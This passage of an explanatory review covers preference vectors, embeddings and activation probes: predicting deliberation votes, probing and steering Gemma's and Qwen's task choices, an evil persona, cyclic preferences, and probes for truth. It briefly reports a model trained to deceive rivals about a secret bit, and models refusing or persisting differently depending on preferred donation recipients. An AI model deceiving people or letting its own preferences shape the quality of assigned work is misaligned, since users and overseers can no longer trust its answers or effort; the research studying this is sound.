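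Retraining improves predictions modestly. The retrained sentence-T5-XL has the highest average accuracy of the embedding models compared, 3.4 points above the original. But accuracy fell on three of the 11 datasets, and predictions got worse for 31.2% of participants, while improving for 51.6%. BGE-large and all-mpnet-base still get most hard triplets wrong. GPT-4o classified 913 of the retrained model's remaining errors and attributed 61% of them to surface similarity.

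The misleading wording in the training data contributes to the gain in accuracy. When the researchers instead trained on triplets in which agreeing texts shared words and opposing texts didn't, accuracy was 67.0% on real votes and 59.3% on hard triplets. Training on opposing opinions without misleading wording therefore produced about half of the gain on real votes, but only a third of the gain on hard triplets.

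### A linear map on the frozen embedding

The second remedy leaves the embedding model unchanged and uses votes on the topic itself. A matrix L turns each embedding into 20 numbers, Lᵀe(x), and the score of statement x for the author of a is

u(a, x) = −|Lᵀe(a) − Lᵀe(x)|².

A statement scores higher the closer it is to the participant's own text in these 20 dimensions. For each dataset, Blair and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model to fit a separate L to some participants' votes, then tested it on other participants. Accuracy was 77.6% on real votes and 81.1% on hard triplets, although the fit used no hard triplets. In the example about legality, the mapped anchor has a cosine similarity of −0.74 with the rewrite that contradicts it and 0.99 with the one that agrees with it. On average, about 50 labelled triplets per topic were enough to beat the retrained model on real votes.

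Blair and colleagues also varied the size of the map and the form of the score:

| Score | Real votes | Hard triplets |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, 1 number per text | 70.1% | 74.0% |
| Distance, 5 numbers | 75.4% | 79.2% |
| Distance, 20 numbers | 77.6% | 81.1% |
| Distance, 100 numbers | 77.3% | 80.3% |
| Distance after a nonlinear map | 73.5% | 66.5% |
| Distance, separate maps for anchor and statement | 77.0% | 73.7% |
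| Dot product instead of distance, 20 numbers | 77.9% | 73.3% |

The nonlinear map, a small neural network, did worse on both tests. Such networks can usually imitate a linear map closely, so this one probably overfitted, as Blair and colleagues suggest. The result suggests that, with this many votes, a linear map can extract most of the usable information about stance, though the embedding may also contain nonlinear information. Sentence-T5-XL's embeddings already contained the information that the linear map extracts, but cosine similarity mixes it with every other difference between the texts. The researchers fitted these maps only to sentence-T5-XL, so we don't know whether BGE-large's embeddings also contain this information.

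Some of the gain on real votes may come from learning which statements are popular. The researchers split the data by participant, so the votes used for fitting can include other people's votes on the same statements. The two abortion surveys have only five and ten statements. A useful baseline would ignore the anchor and rank statements by their approval among the training participants. The popularity of particular statements is less likely to explain the 81.1% on hard triplets, because GPT-4o wrote those texts afterwards.

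Combining the two remedies by fitting the map to the retrained embeddings gave 78.0% on real votes and 87.4% on hard triplets. Blair and colleagues suggest that a map tuned on real votes picks up some nuisance directions because they help predict those votes. Retraining weakens these directions before the map is fitted, which makes little difference on real votes but helps when wording is misleading.

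### A preference vector for each person

Multiplying out the squared distances shows how this score relates to a preference vector. The term that depends only on the anchor cancels when we compare two statements, which leaves

u(a, p) − u(a, n) = w_a·(e(p) − e(n)) + |Lᵀe(n)|² − |Lᵀe(p)|²,

where w_a = 2LLᵀe(a).

The first term has the same form as in section 1, except that w_a belongs to the person who wrote a. Plain cosine similarity uses e(a) itself. Multiplying by LLᵀ removes everything outside the 20 directions and reweights what is left. (Rotating the 20 coordinates changes L but not LLᵀ, so w_a avoids that part of the arbitrariness described in section 7.)

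The other two terms are the squared lengths of the statements' mapped vectors, not their word counts. They allow a moderate person to prefer a moderate statement. Suppose L maps each text to one number, with a participant's own text at 1 and two statements at 1 and 3. The first term alone gives the statements scores of 2 and 6, so the more extreme one scores higher. Subtracting the squared lengths, 1 and 9, changes the scores to 1 and −3, and the moderate statement then scores higher.

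This is an ideal point model. In *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, Xu and Davenport (2020) describe the ideal point as the combination of features a person would like best, with preference falling as distance from it grows. Political scientists have long used such models to estimate legislators' positions from their votes.

Replacing the distance with a dot product, which drops the length terms, made no measurable difference on real votes, where accuracy went from 77.6% to 77.9%, but it lowered accuracy on hard triplets by 7.8 points. Blair and colleagues suggest that length may reflect a statement's quality, but they didn't test this.

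Learning an ideal point from votes takes many comparisons, particularly if the distance measure is also unknown. *One for All* (Canal, Mason and colleagues, 2022) gives the number of comparisons each person must provide when people share a distance measure but have different ideal points. In 20 dimensions, the measure has 210 unknowns and each ideal point has 20. One person would have to provide at least 230 comparisons, even if each revealed the exact difference between two distances. With a hundred people, the comparisons needed to learn the measure are divided among them, so each could provide about 22.

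Blair and colleagues do not need even those 22, because they take the ideal point from what the participant wrote. Once L is fitted, a new participant gets a preference vector before casting any votes. However, the text must contain enough information about the participant's views. GPT-4o classified errors for Bowling Green, where comments are short, and attributed 73% of them to anchors that gave too little indication of the person's views.

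### When opposed groups share one vector

A single vector for everyone can hide disagreement. Suppose half the participants always vote one way and the other half always vote the opposite way on the same pairs. For every winner-minus-loser difference z in one group's data, there is a −z in the other's. The mean difference is zero, so the best single vector is also zero (section 6). The model then gives every statement a 50% chance against every other, just as it would if the participants had no preferences.

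If the split is 70 to 30, the vector fits the majority's preferences. At best, it predicts all of the majority's choices correctly and all of the minority's incorrectly, for an overall accuracy of 70%.

Personal vectors avoid this even when L has only one column, l. Each person's vector is then 2(l·e(a))l, so everyone shares the direction l, but two people's vectors have opposite signs if l·e(a) is positive for one person's text and negative for the other's. Eldagla and colleagues showed that the sign matters using 60 simulated users who often disagreed. One vector for everyone predicted 52.2% of choices, and each user's own vector predicted 91.1%. Accuracy was 89.0% when all users shared a direction but could have positive or negative weights on it, and 50.9% when the weights had to be positive.

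Personal vectors gave no reliable benefit on real chatbot data (section 6). They could well matter more in deliberation, because people may disagree more about abortion or the minimum wage than about which chatbot answer is better. But Blair and colleagues don't report results for a single vector fitted to everyone's votes, so we can't tell how much of their 77.6% depends on personal vectors.

Real groups are seldom exact opposites. For the general case, in *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that a Bradley-Terry model fit to people who disagree ranks texts by their Borda count, which is the share of people who prefer a text to another, averaged over all the other texts. The proof assumes that every text can have its own score and that all pairs are equally common in the data. A linear score w·e(x) is more restricted, so it may only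 approximate this ranking.

The Borda count can choose a statement other than the one most people prefer. Suppose 55% of people rank three statements A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. A gets 55% support against each of the others, so its Borda count, which is its average support, is 0.55. B gets 45% against A and 100% against C, so it wins with 0.725. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this rule favours broadly acceptable answers over polarising ones, which critics say rewards blandness.

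That may suit an organiser looking for common ground, but it can harm a minority with different needs. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training the chatbot on a shared score makes it mention the grant less often, which helps most users slightly but could greatly harm poorer students.

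*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) shows that the loss can be large when the majority is very small. If 51% prefer one answer and 49% the other, giving everyone the first leaves 49% dissatisfied, and choosing at random in those proportions leaves each person dissatisfied about half the time. The paper's remedy is similar to LoRe (section 6).

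### What organisers can use the embeddings for

Blair and colleagues tested how well their methods rank statements for one participant at a time. This test doesn't show that a given distance means the same degree of agreement for two different people. They did compare similarity with ratings on a scale from 0 to 6. In one of the abortion surveys, the linear map raised the rank correlation between similarity and rating from 0.42 to 0.72. In the chatbot survey, the map raised the correlation only from 0.25 to 0.33.

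The retrained embeddings and the linear map grouped people only slightly better than the original embeddings. When the researchers clustered Remesh participants by the embeddings of their own comments, participants approved of comments from their own cluster more often than comments from other clusters. The gap was 5.6 percentage points with the original embeddings, 6.7 with the retrained ones and 6.6 with the linear map. Only the improvement from retraining was statistically significant.

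Blair and colleagues recommend using these embeddings to make sense of a discussion and bring out a range of views, but warn against treating them as anyone's considered judgement or as a basis for binding decisions. Even with the linear map, the predictions are wrong for more than one pair in five.

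## Which tasks a language model chooses: text embeddings against internal activations

In most cases so far, the model that supplied the embeddings took no part in the choices. When the chooser is a language model with public weights, researchers can fit a preference vector to its activations and compare it with one fitted to another model's embeddings of the same texts. Those embeddings describe what a text is about but contain no information about the chooser. If the embeddings predict the choices as well as the activations do, the activations give no evidence of anything beyond the content of the texts.

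In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) compare how well text embeddings and internal activations predict the tasks chosen by Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B. They offered each model two tasks at a time, such as a maths problem and a short story, and let it complete whichever it chose. A vector fitted to the activations predicts the choices well, even on unfamiliar topics. Adding the vector to Gemma's activations can almost completely determine which task Gemma picks. An earlier LessWrong post about the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, reported similar predictions but much weaker control over choices.

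### Fitting utilities before the probe

The paper's 6,000 tasks include real user queries, competition maths and harmful requests. Following *Utility Engineering*, Gilg and colleagues first gave each task a score of its own, called its utility, and found the utilities that best fit the choices. The post gives the formula as

P(A beats B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B),

where μ is a task's utility (not the mean difference, as in earlier sections) and Φ is the cumulative normal curve from Thurstone's model. In a second step, they fitted a linear regression with a ridge penalty that predicts each task's utility from the model's activations. They recorded these activations at the end of a prompt containing only that task, so the probe never sees the alternative.

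Sinha and colleagues skip the first step and fit a logistic regression directly to differences in activations, as in section 1. The two methods are closer than they look. Let r_i be the probe's error on task i, and r̄ the average error over n tasks. A regression with an intercept minimises the spread of the errors around their average (plus the penalty), and

Σ (r_i − r̄)² = (1/n) Σ (r_i − r_j)²,

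where the second sum runs over all pairs of tasks. Each r_i − r_j is the utility gap between two tasks minus w·(h_i − h_j), where h_i is the activation vector for task i. The second step is therefore also a regression on differences. But it uses every possible pair, including pairs the model never saw, and it predicts the size of the utility gap instead of which task won.

Fitting utilities as a first step requires comparing each text many times (about 15 in the post), whereas texts in human feedback data typically appear in only one comparison. But it lets researchers check how well any single scale fits the choices before using activations. The utilities in the post matched only about 87% of choices, which caps the probe's accuracy, and the probe reached 77%.

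An ordinary regression has the drawback of giving badly measured utilities as much weight as well-measured ones. When the post's author repeated the procedure on another model, GPT-OSS-120B, frequent refusals probably made the utilities of harmful requests noisy. The probe predicted utilities on safety-related topics better when its training data excluded those topics.

Topic also matters more here than it does for two answers to the same question. The choice may be between a maths problem and a harmful request, so subtracting one embedding from the other doesn't remove topic. According to the post, Gemma strongly prefers maths and fiction and strongly avoids harmful requests, so a probe could do well just by recognising topics.

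### How much the text alone predicts

Suppose Gemma liked all maths problems equally and all stories equally. A probe that only recognised topics would predict new maths problems perfectly, but it would have nothing to go on for a topic it had never seen. Gilg and colleagues therefore train the probe on all topics but one and test it on the one they left out. These are the correlations between predicted and fitted utilities:

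| Source of the probe's input | Familiar topics | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma activations (post) | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Gemma activations (paper) | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Qwen activations (paper) | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Small text encoder (post) | – | 0.35 |

The text encoder (embedding model) in the last row, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, explains about 12% of the variation in utilities on new topics, compared with 67% for Gemma's activations. A reader of the post objected that a model with only 22 million parameters was an unfair baseline, and the author then tried Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which has several hundred times as many. Activations from the pretrained version of Gemma, before its training as an assistant, had reached a correlation of 0.63. The larger encoder did almost as well, closing roughly half of the gap.

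As a baseline, the paper trains a probe on this larger encoder's embeddings to predict the same utilities. The activation probes predict them better for both language models, and the gap is larger on new topics. Much of what the activation probes predict can therefore be predicted from the text of the task, but not all of it.

The encoder's share may include more than topic, because off-the-shelf embeddings can have a direction for pleasantness (section 4) and a probe trained on utilities may use it. Gilg and colleagues accept that their baseline captures some evaluation as well as description.

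The activations' extra accuracy may come from Gemma's valuation of a task, or the activations may simply describe the task better than the encoder's embeddings do. As a control, the same reader suggested predicting one language model's choices from another's activations. If a model's own activations predict its choices better than an equally capable model's activations do, they probably contain something specific to the model making the choices. The author replied that models tend to have similar preferences, so the test would be informative only if the two models' preferences differed enough.

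### Descriptive and evaluative directions

Gilg and colleagues distinguish descriptive representations, such as that of an ice cream as cold, from evaluative ones, such as that of an ice cream as good. They expect an evaluative direction to pass three tests. It should predict preferences among things that have little else in common, its scores should change when preferences change, and altering it should alter choices. (They are interested partly because some theories tie evaluative representations to welfare, but they don't claim that language models have experiences.)

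The second test keeps the tasks fixed and changes the language model's preferences with an instruction such as "You adore cheese". An encoder that reads only the task gives it the same score with or without the instruction, so a fair baseline must read the instruction too. Even then, the ranking would stay the same if the instruction added the same vector to every task's representation, because that vector would cancel in the difference between two tasks (section 1). To change the ranking, the instruction must affect the representations of different tasks differently.

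When instructions change which tasks Gemma chooses, the probe's scores on its activations also change. The author gave Gemma instructions about eight subjects, such as cats and gardening, and compared the change in how often it chose a task with the change in the probe's score. The correlation was 0.95 for tasks about the subject named in the instruction and 0.65 for all tasks. The author also fitted new utilities under the instructions. Their correlation with the original utilities was only 0.11, but the original probe predicted them from the new activations with a correlation of 0.63.

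Another test in the paper changes one sentence in a ten-sentence biography so that the character either loves or hates a subject. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen, the matching task's score rose more than any of the other 49 tasks' scores. Gilg and colleagues argue that a descriptive probe should miss the single edit. That seems too strong, since an encoder given the biography would also process the edited sentence. Running an encoder on these biographies would test the claim.

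### A persona with reversed preferences

The most direct comparison with the encoder uses an evil persona who enjoys cruelty and finds constructive tasks disgusting. Gilg and colleagues took 500 harmful requests, paired each with a harmless one on the same topic, and added an answer that did what the request asked. They then measured the average score of the harmful conversation minus that of the harmless one:

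| Probe | No persona | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B embeddings | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Only the activation probe comes to score the harmful conversations higher. This is good evidence that it measures more than the encoder does, because both probes had the same training target and the encoder received the same conversations, including the persona. But the encoder's gap also shrank by about two thirds, so an outside model can detect much of the change from the text.

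The reversal is also less general than it looks in the table. It appeared only in Gemma at the end of the answer. The gap shrank without changing sign at the end of the user's request in Gemma and at both points in Qwen. The encoder did better on other subjects. It separated true statements from false ones about as well as the activations did, and its preference for true ones reversed under an instruction to lie.

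Gilg and colleagues also fitted separate utilities for each of six personas. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with those of the default assistant. If the assistant's probe merely predicted what the assistant would like, its correlation with the evil persona's utilities should be about as low. It was +0.24, which is higher than expected but explains only 6% of the variation. The post had reported −0.16 for a persona with the same name and character but a different set of tasks, so the positive result may depend on the details of the setup.

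When trained on one of the seven characters (the six personas and the assistant) and tested on another, the probe did better across all 42 combinations than the similarity of the two characters' utilities would suggest. Its predictions still leaned towards the character it was trained on. Among the six personas, they had an average correlation of 0.67 with the training persona's utilities and 0.43 with the test persona's. The seven vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.09, but this is a poor guide to how far their scores agree, as section 7 explained.

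Probe transfer was mixed for personas created by further training rather than by a prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on the ordinary assistant transferred to eleven characters better than the similarity between the assistant's utilities and theirs would suggest. In Qwen, transfer between the assistant and a version trained to be sadistic was close to zero in both directions.

### Steering the choice

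Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to see whether its behaviour changes. Gilg and colleagues added the preference vector at the words of one task and subtracted it at the words of the other. The results differ greatly between the post and the paper, and between the two models:

| Experiment | Pairs | Effect on choosing the favoured task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, post | 300, all with an uncertain choice | About 17 percentage points |
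| Gemma, paper | 150 | From 1% to 99% |
| Qwen, paper | 10 | At most 6 percentage points in the main test |

For Gemma, the paper's range runs from subtracting 6% of the activations' typical size to adding 6%. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The researchers extended the range to 6% after seeing results on these pairs, so the exact endpoints are exploratory, but an effect this large is unlikely to depend on the choice of endpoints.

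The choice of layer may explain why the post found so much less. Gemma processes text in 62 successive layers, and the post used the vector from layer 31, where prediction was best. The paper finds that steering works mainly in layers 17 to 26. The researchers also copied the activations at the end of one prompt into another prompt with the same two tasks in the opposite order. This reversed Gemma's choice more than half the time in layers 28 to 34 and almost never before layer 25. By layer 31, the information that determines the choice seems to have moved from the words of the tasks to the end of the prompt, so changing the tasks' own activations at that point would have little effect.

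The probe predicts utilities better on Qwen than on Gemma (0.95 against 0.87 at the layers compared), but steering hardly works on Qwen. Increasing the strength up to 40-fold raised the effect to between 5 and 17 points, with no steady trend. Qwen routes each word through only some of its parts, which may make a single added vector less effective, but ten pairs are too few to establish the cause. The next section covers the more general question of whether the directions that predict best also steer best.

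Even where steering works, the vector might mark a task as prominent rather than good. A reader of the post raised a similar possibility, that the probe detects what is likely to come up in the answer. The author replied that the probe reads each task alone, when Gemma isn't being offered a choice. That is a fair answer about prediction, but adding a vector to one task's words could still draw attention to that task, and Gilg and colleagues say their evidence doesn't rule out every explanation of this kind. Asking Gemma which task it would rather avoid could help separate the two explanations. Boosting task A should make Gemma name B if the vector represents value, but A if it represents prominence.

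The paper has better evidence against another explanation, that the vector makes the model follow its persona more closely. Boosting a harmless task made even the evil persona choose it, against the persona's instructions.

Gemma can still choose without this direction. When Gilg and colleagues removed it from the activations, 98–99% of choices stayed the same. Removing a random direction changed more of them, which is odd if the preference vector matters. The researchers suggest that many other directions contribute to the choice. Another possibility is that a few coordinates have very large values, as in the models of section 7. A random direction would overlap with those coordinates, while the preference vector may give them little weight, so removing the preference vector would disturb the activations less.

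As with the gender direction in section 3, a probe refitted after the first vector is removed still predicts utilities almost as well on familiar topics. It fails on new topics, so the first vector contains most of what generalises. But this second vector predicts the utilities of 20 personas nearly as well as the first, with a median correlation of 0.55 against 0.58, so one direction is not enough to describe how personas change preferences.

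### Preferences that run in a circle

A single score per text can't represent circular preferences (section 1). If a chooser prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, any vector gets at least one of the three pairs wrong.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, allow for cycles by giving each text two numbers, (a, b), instead of one. The log-odds that text 1 beats text 2 are

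a₁b₂ − b₁a₂.

If b is 1 for every text, the log-odds are a₁ − a₂, as in the Bradley-Terry model. If b varies, preferences can form a cycle. For three texts equally spaced around a circle, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with log-odds of 0.87, or 70% of the time. The full model adds up the log-odds from several such pairs of numbers.

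A linear version for frozen embeddings would give A log-odds of e(A)·Ke(B), where K is a matrix that changes sign when transposed. This no longer depends only on the embedding difference. If the embeddings are t + a and t + b, with a shared topic t, the log-odds become

a·Kb + (a − b)·Kt.

The second term is the formula from section 1 with Kt as the preference vector, so the vector varies with the topic. For example, mentioning sustainability could count in favour of an answer about home insulation but against one about evening wear. A single w can't represent this difference (section 5).

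Zhang and colleagues built four datasets to contain cycles. One, for example, ranks honesty above truthfulness, truthfulness above helpfulness and helpfulness above honesty. Bradley-Terry reward models got 50–63% of the pairs right, and the new model got all of them right. On the general benchmark RewardBench, the gain was 7.4 points with a small language model but only 1.3 points with a larger one, so ordinary preference data may not contain many cycles.

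### Several orderings in one model

Language models' choices do not always follow a single ordering. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven models compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

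Their test checks for more than cycles. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, then under any model with one score per item and independent noise, A must beat C at least 80% of the time. A rate of 60% would violate this even though the three choices still form a consistent order. Violations were more common than such models allow, and they remained after the researchers held the wording and option order fixed.

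They propose that a model draws on several orderings, each consistent by itself. If it uses the orderings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often, A beats B two times out of three, B beats C equally often, and so does C against A. In terms of preference vectors, the probability of a choice becomes

Σ π_k σ(w_k·z),

where π_k is how often the model uses vector w_k. Averaging the vectors first would give a single vector again and lose the cycle.

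On held-out pairs, this mixture generally predicted choices at least as well as a single ordering. The gains were largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and populations. The number of orderings also varied. Gemma 4 31B had one for moral dilemmas and about three for jokes, while DeepSeek-R1 14B had nearly five for moral dilemmas.

A model can have several orderings without having several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third by population among 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one, which shows confusion about a fact rather than different values. Chawla and colleagues also note that correlated noise could produce similar data, and that no independent evidence yet confirms the orderings they infer.

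Other data fit a single ordering well. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. These utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices on average and passed checks for transitivity. The two findings are compatible because a single scale can predict most winners and still be wrong about how often they win.

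A single vector w can also order tasks differently for each persona when applied to Gemma's activations, because the activations for a task change with the persona and a frozen embedding of the task does not. Within a given prompt, w still produces only one ordering. The 13% of choices that the post's utilities failed to match could reflect random variation or a mixture of orderings, and a single w can't represent a mixture.

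### From choices to other behaviour

A preference vector is more informative if the choices behind it predict what a model does elsewhere. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, February 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, asked five leading models which of 72 possible donation recipients they preferred, then looked at the models' behaviour in separate conversations.

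The stated preferences predicted advice about donations with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. This is not very surprising, since asking which recipient a user should support is close to asking which one the model prefers. The models also refused more often when the advice concerned less preferred recipients.

Effects on the quality of work were much weaker. The researchers told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a given recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one tended the opposite way, and two showed no clear effect. In one model, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. On longer tasks that required tools, Slama and colleagues found no effect, but they tested only ten recipients per model and could have missed a small effect. But *Value Leakage* (July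 2026) found that models' persistence in such a task depended on who would receive the donation.

Fitted utilities can also fail to predict behaviour in other settings. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a gap between its models' utilities and their behaviour, despite the 94% accuracy on choices. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), preferences fitted to models' answers mispredicted their moves in the final round of several games, when there were no later rounds to plan for. Every model earned more for itself than those preferences predicted.

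The choices that Gilg and colleagues study are closer to behaviour than these stated preferences, because the model goes on to do the task it picks. But the vector describes a choice between two tasks, and the evidence on donations suggests that it may be of little use for predicting how well a model does an assigned task.

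## True and false statements: the direction that predicts and the direction that steers

Gilg and colleagues' preference vector predicted Qwen's choices better than Gemma's, but steering with it changed Gemma's choices far more. Research on how language models represent truth provides more evidence about this gap between predicting and steering. Researchers in that area also began with pairs of texts, each made of a statement and its negation, and looked for a direction that separates the true statement from the false one.

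### Looking for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find out from a model's activations which answer to a question is true, even if the model's own answer is wrong. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), doesn't use labels. It has four steps:

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
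2. Record the model's activations for both texts.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activations from those of every "Yes" text, and do the same for "No", to remove the effect of the words themselves.
4. Fit a linear probe that turns activations into a probability p that the text is true.

The fit minimises the average over pairs of

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))².

The first term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that always gives 50% would achieve that, so the second term rewards making one of the probabilities close to zero. The formula doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues chose the labeling that gave the higher accuracy.

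CCS was 71.2% accurate on average across five models and ten datasets. The models' own answers were 67.2% accurate after a correction for favouring one answer, and logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%. In one model, a prefix of wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of the model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed above 80%. This suggests that activations can contain information that the answers don't show. However, models behaved similarly when the answers in the prefix were correct, so the prefix may have lowered accuracy just by being unusual.

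### Why the pairing does most of the work

A simpler method does almost as well. It subtracts the "No" activations from the "Yes" activations in each pair and takes the first principal component of the differences. In Burns and colleagues' tests, it was 70.1% accurate. Emmons argued in 2023 that most of the accuracy therefore comes from the contrast pairs and that the consistency formula adds little. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues largely agree in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), where they found that the two methods make similar predictions.

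The algebra helps explain why. If s is a text's score along some direction after step 3, the variance of the differences along that direction is

E[s(yes)²] + E[s(no)²] − 2E[s(yes)s(no)].

This is large when the two texts in a pair have opposite scores that are far from zero. The first principal component therefore already favours confident, opposite scores, much as the CCS formula does.

The share q of questions for which "Yes" is the right answer also matters. If truth adds t to the difference when "Yes" is right and −t when "No" is right, it contributes a variance of 4q(1 − q)|t|². This is |t|² at q = 0.5 but only 0.36|t|² at q = 0.9, where step 3 subtracts most of the effect of truth along with the effect of the words. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets, which requires knowing the answers. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* found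 that CCS can fail without this balance.

### Banana, Shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether these methods find truth or just the most prominent feature. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, contrast pairs built from film reviews. Each pair called the same review positive in one prompt and negative in the other. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest.

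The unsupervised methods identified the sentiment of the reviews well without the extra word, but adding it reduced their accuracy to 50%, the same as guessing. The first principal component instead separated the Banana prompts from the Shed prompts. CCS also separated them, with 100% accuracy in many of its 50 runs, which differed only in their random starting points.

Both texts in a pair end with the same random word. Subtraction would cancel the word's effect if it always added the same vector (section 1). The effect remains because the word changes the activations for "positive" differently from those for "negative".

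A more realistic version added a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive", with Alice's opinion chosen at random. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the direction may only track whether the word in her opinion matches the word in the answer, rather than represent the opinion itself.

The effect was weaker in other settings. With a version of the language model T5 trained to follow instructions, Alice had to repeat her opinion several times to have a similar effect. On a topic-classification dataset, Chinchilla's first principal component predicted the right answer despite the random words. In another experiment, the prompt described Alice as an anti-capitalist who avoids answering "company". Almost half of the CCS probes then predicted Alice's answer, but the other methods remained accurate.

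Farquhar and colleagues also proved that the CCS formula doesn't favour truth over other yes-or-no features. For any such feature h of the questions, such as whether the prompt ends in "Banana", setting p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h gives two probabilities that add up to one, and one of them is zero. Both terms of the formula are then zero, the best possible value. The theorem doesn't show that a linear probe can represent every such feature, or that training would find it. That depends on the activations, and in the experiments training sometimes finds the wrong feature. Removing one distractor may not help because, as *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes, the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge either.

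### What labels can and can't fix

Labels solve the Banana problem. The random word is unrelated to the review's sentiment, so a fit to enough labelled examples gives it almost no weight. But labels can't separate two features that always occur together in the training data.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game. A language model's instructions include a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to allies and falsely to rivals. The true bit and the expected answer are always the same with allies and opposite with rivals, so a probe trained only on conversations with allies could have learned either.

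Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it deceived every rival. On conversations with rivals, the probe trained on allies had an AUC of 0.006 for the true bit, so it ranked them almost perfectly backwards. One might conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth. But a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. (It had about twice as many examples, and since the prompt states the bit, it may just have read a copy.)

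Held-out data of the same kind don't resolve the ambiguity. In a related test on Llama-3.1-8B, two probes were perfect on held-out conversations with allies, but when rivals replaced the allies in the same conversations, one probe scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

Farquhar and colleagues mention a further problem with supervised searches for a model's knowledge. The labels record what people believe to be true, which the model may not know. Preference vectors avoid this problem because their labels are the choices themselves, but they are still open to the ambiguity in Jayabahu's game. If the politer reply is always the more careful one, neither the training pairs nor similar held-out pairs can show which trait people reward.

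### From the best probe to the mean difference

Even when a direction reliably detects truth, adding it to the activations may not make a model more truthful. Sadeghi and Becker tested this with the family of directions mentioned in section 2. When the penalty is small, the direction is a probe that separates true texts from false ones well. As the penalty grows, the direction approaches the mean difference between their activations. They tested 14 directions, 13 with penalties from a thousandth to a thousand times the average variance per coordinate, and the mean difference itself.

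The models were LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, and the two main concepts were truthfulness and sentiment. For truthfulness, the texts were 5,882 true and false answers from TruthfulQA, and the steering effect was the change in the log-likelihood of a true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, the texts were 2,000 Yelp reviews, and the steering effect was the change in the log-odds of positive over negative words at the end of "Overall, the experience was".

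A strong push in almost any direction disturbs a model, so Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at the same side effect. They measured how much steering changed the model's next-word probabilities after 200 unrelated sentences, using Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. They scored each direction at the strength that matched the side effect of adding the mean difference at a tenth of the activations' size, or a hundredth for Gemma. This side effect was between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats, the unit of the divergence.

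In all six combinations of model and concept, the direction that predicted best was closer to the probe end than the direction that steered best. The AUC for prediction peaked at 0.96 to 0.98, with penalties between 0.3 and 3 times the average variance, and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the mean difference. The last three columns of the table give the steering effect at a penalty of 1, as a fraction of the mean difference's effect.

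| Concept and model | Penalty that steers best | Predicted effect | Measured effect | Measured, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 316 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 100–316 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 32 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 32 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 32 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 10–32 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.54 |

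Haufe and colleagues' example from section 2 shows why the two directions can differ. The second sensor picks up only the heartbeat, so the best probe, (1, −1), subtracts its reading from the first sensor's. But a stronger brain signal changes only the first sensor, so it moves the readings along (1, 0). Adding (1, −1) to the readings imitates a brain signal two units stronger and a heartbeat one unit weaker.

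### Where the simple explanation fails

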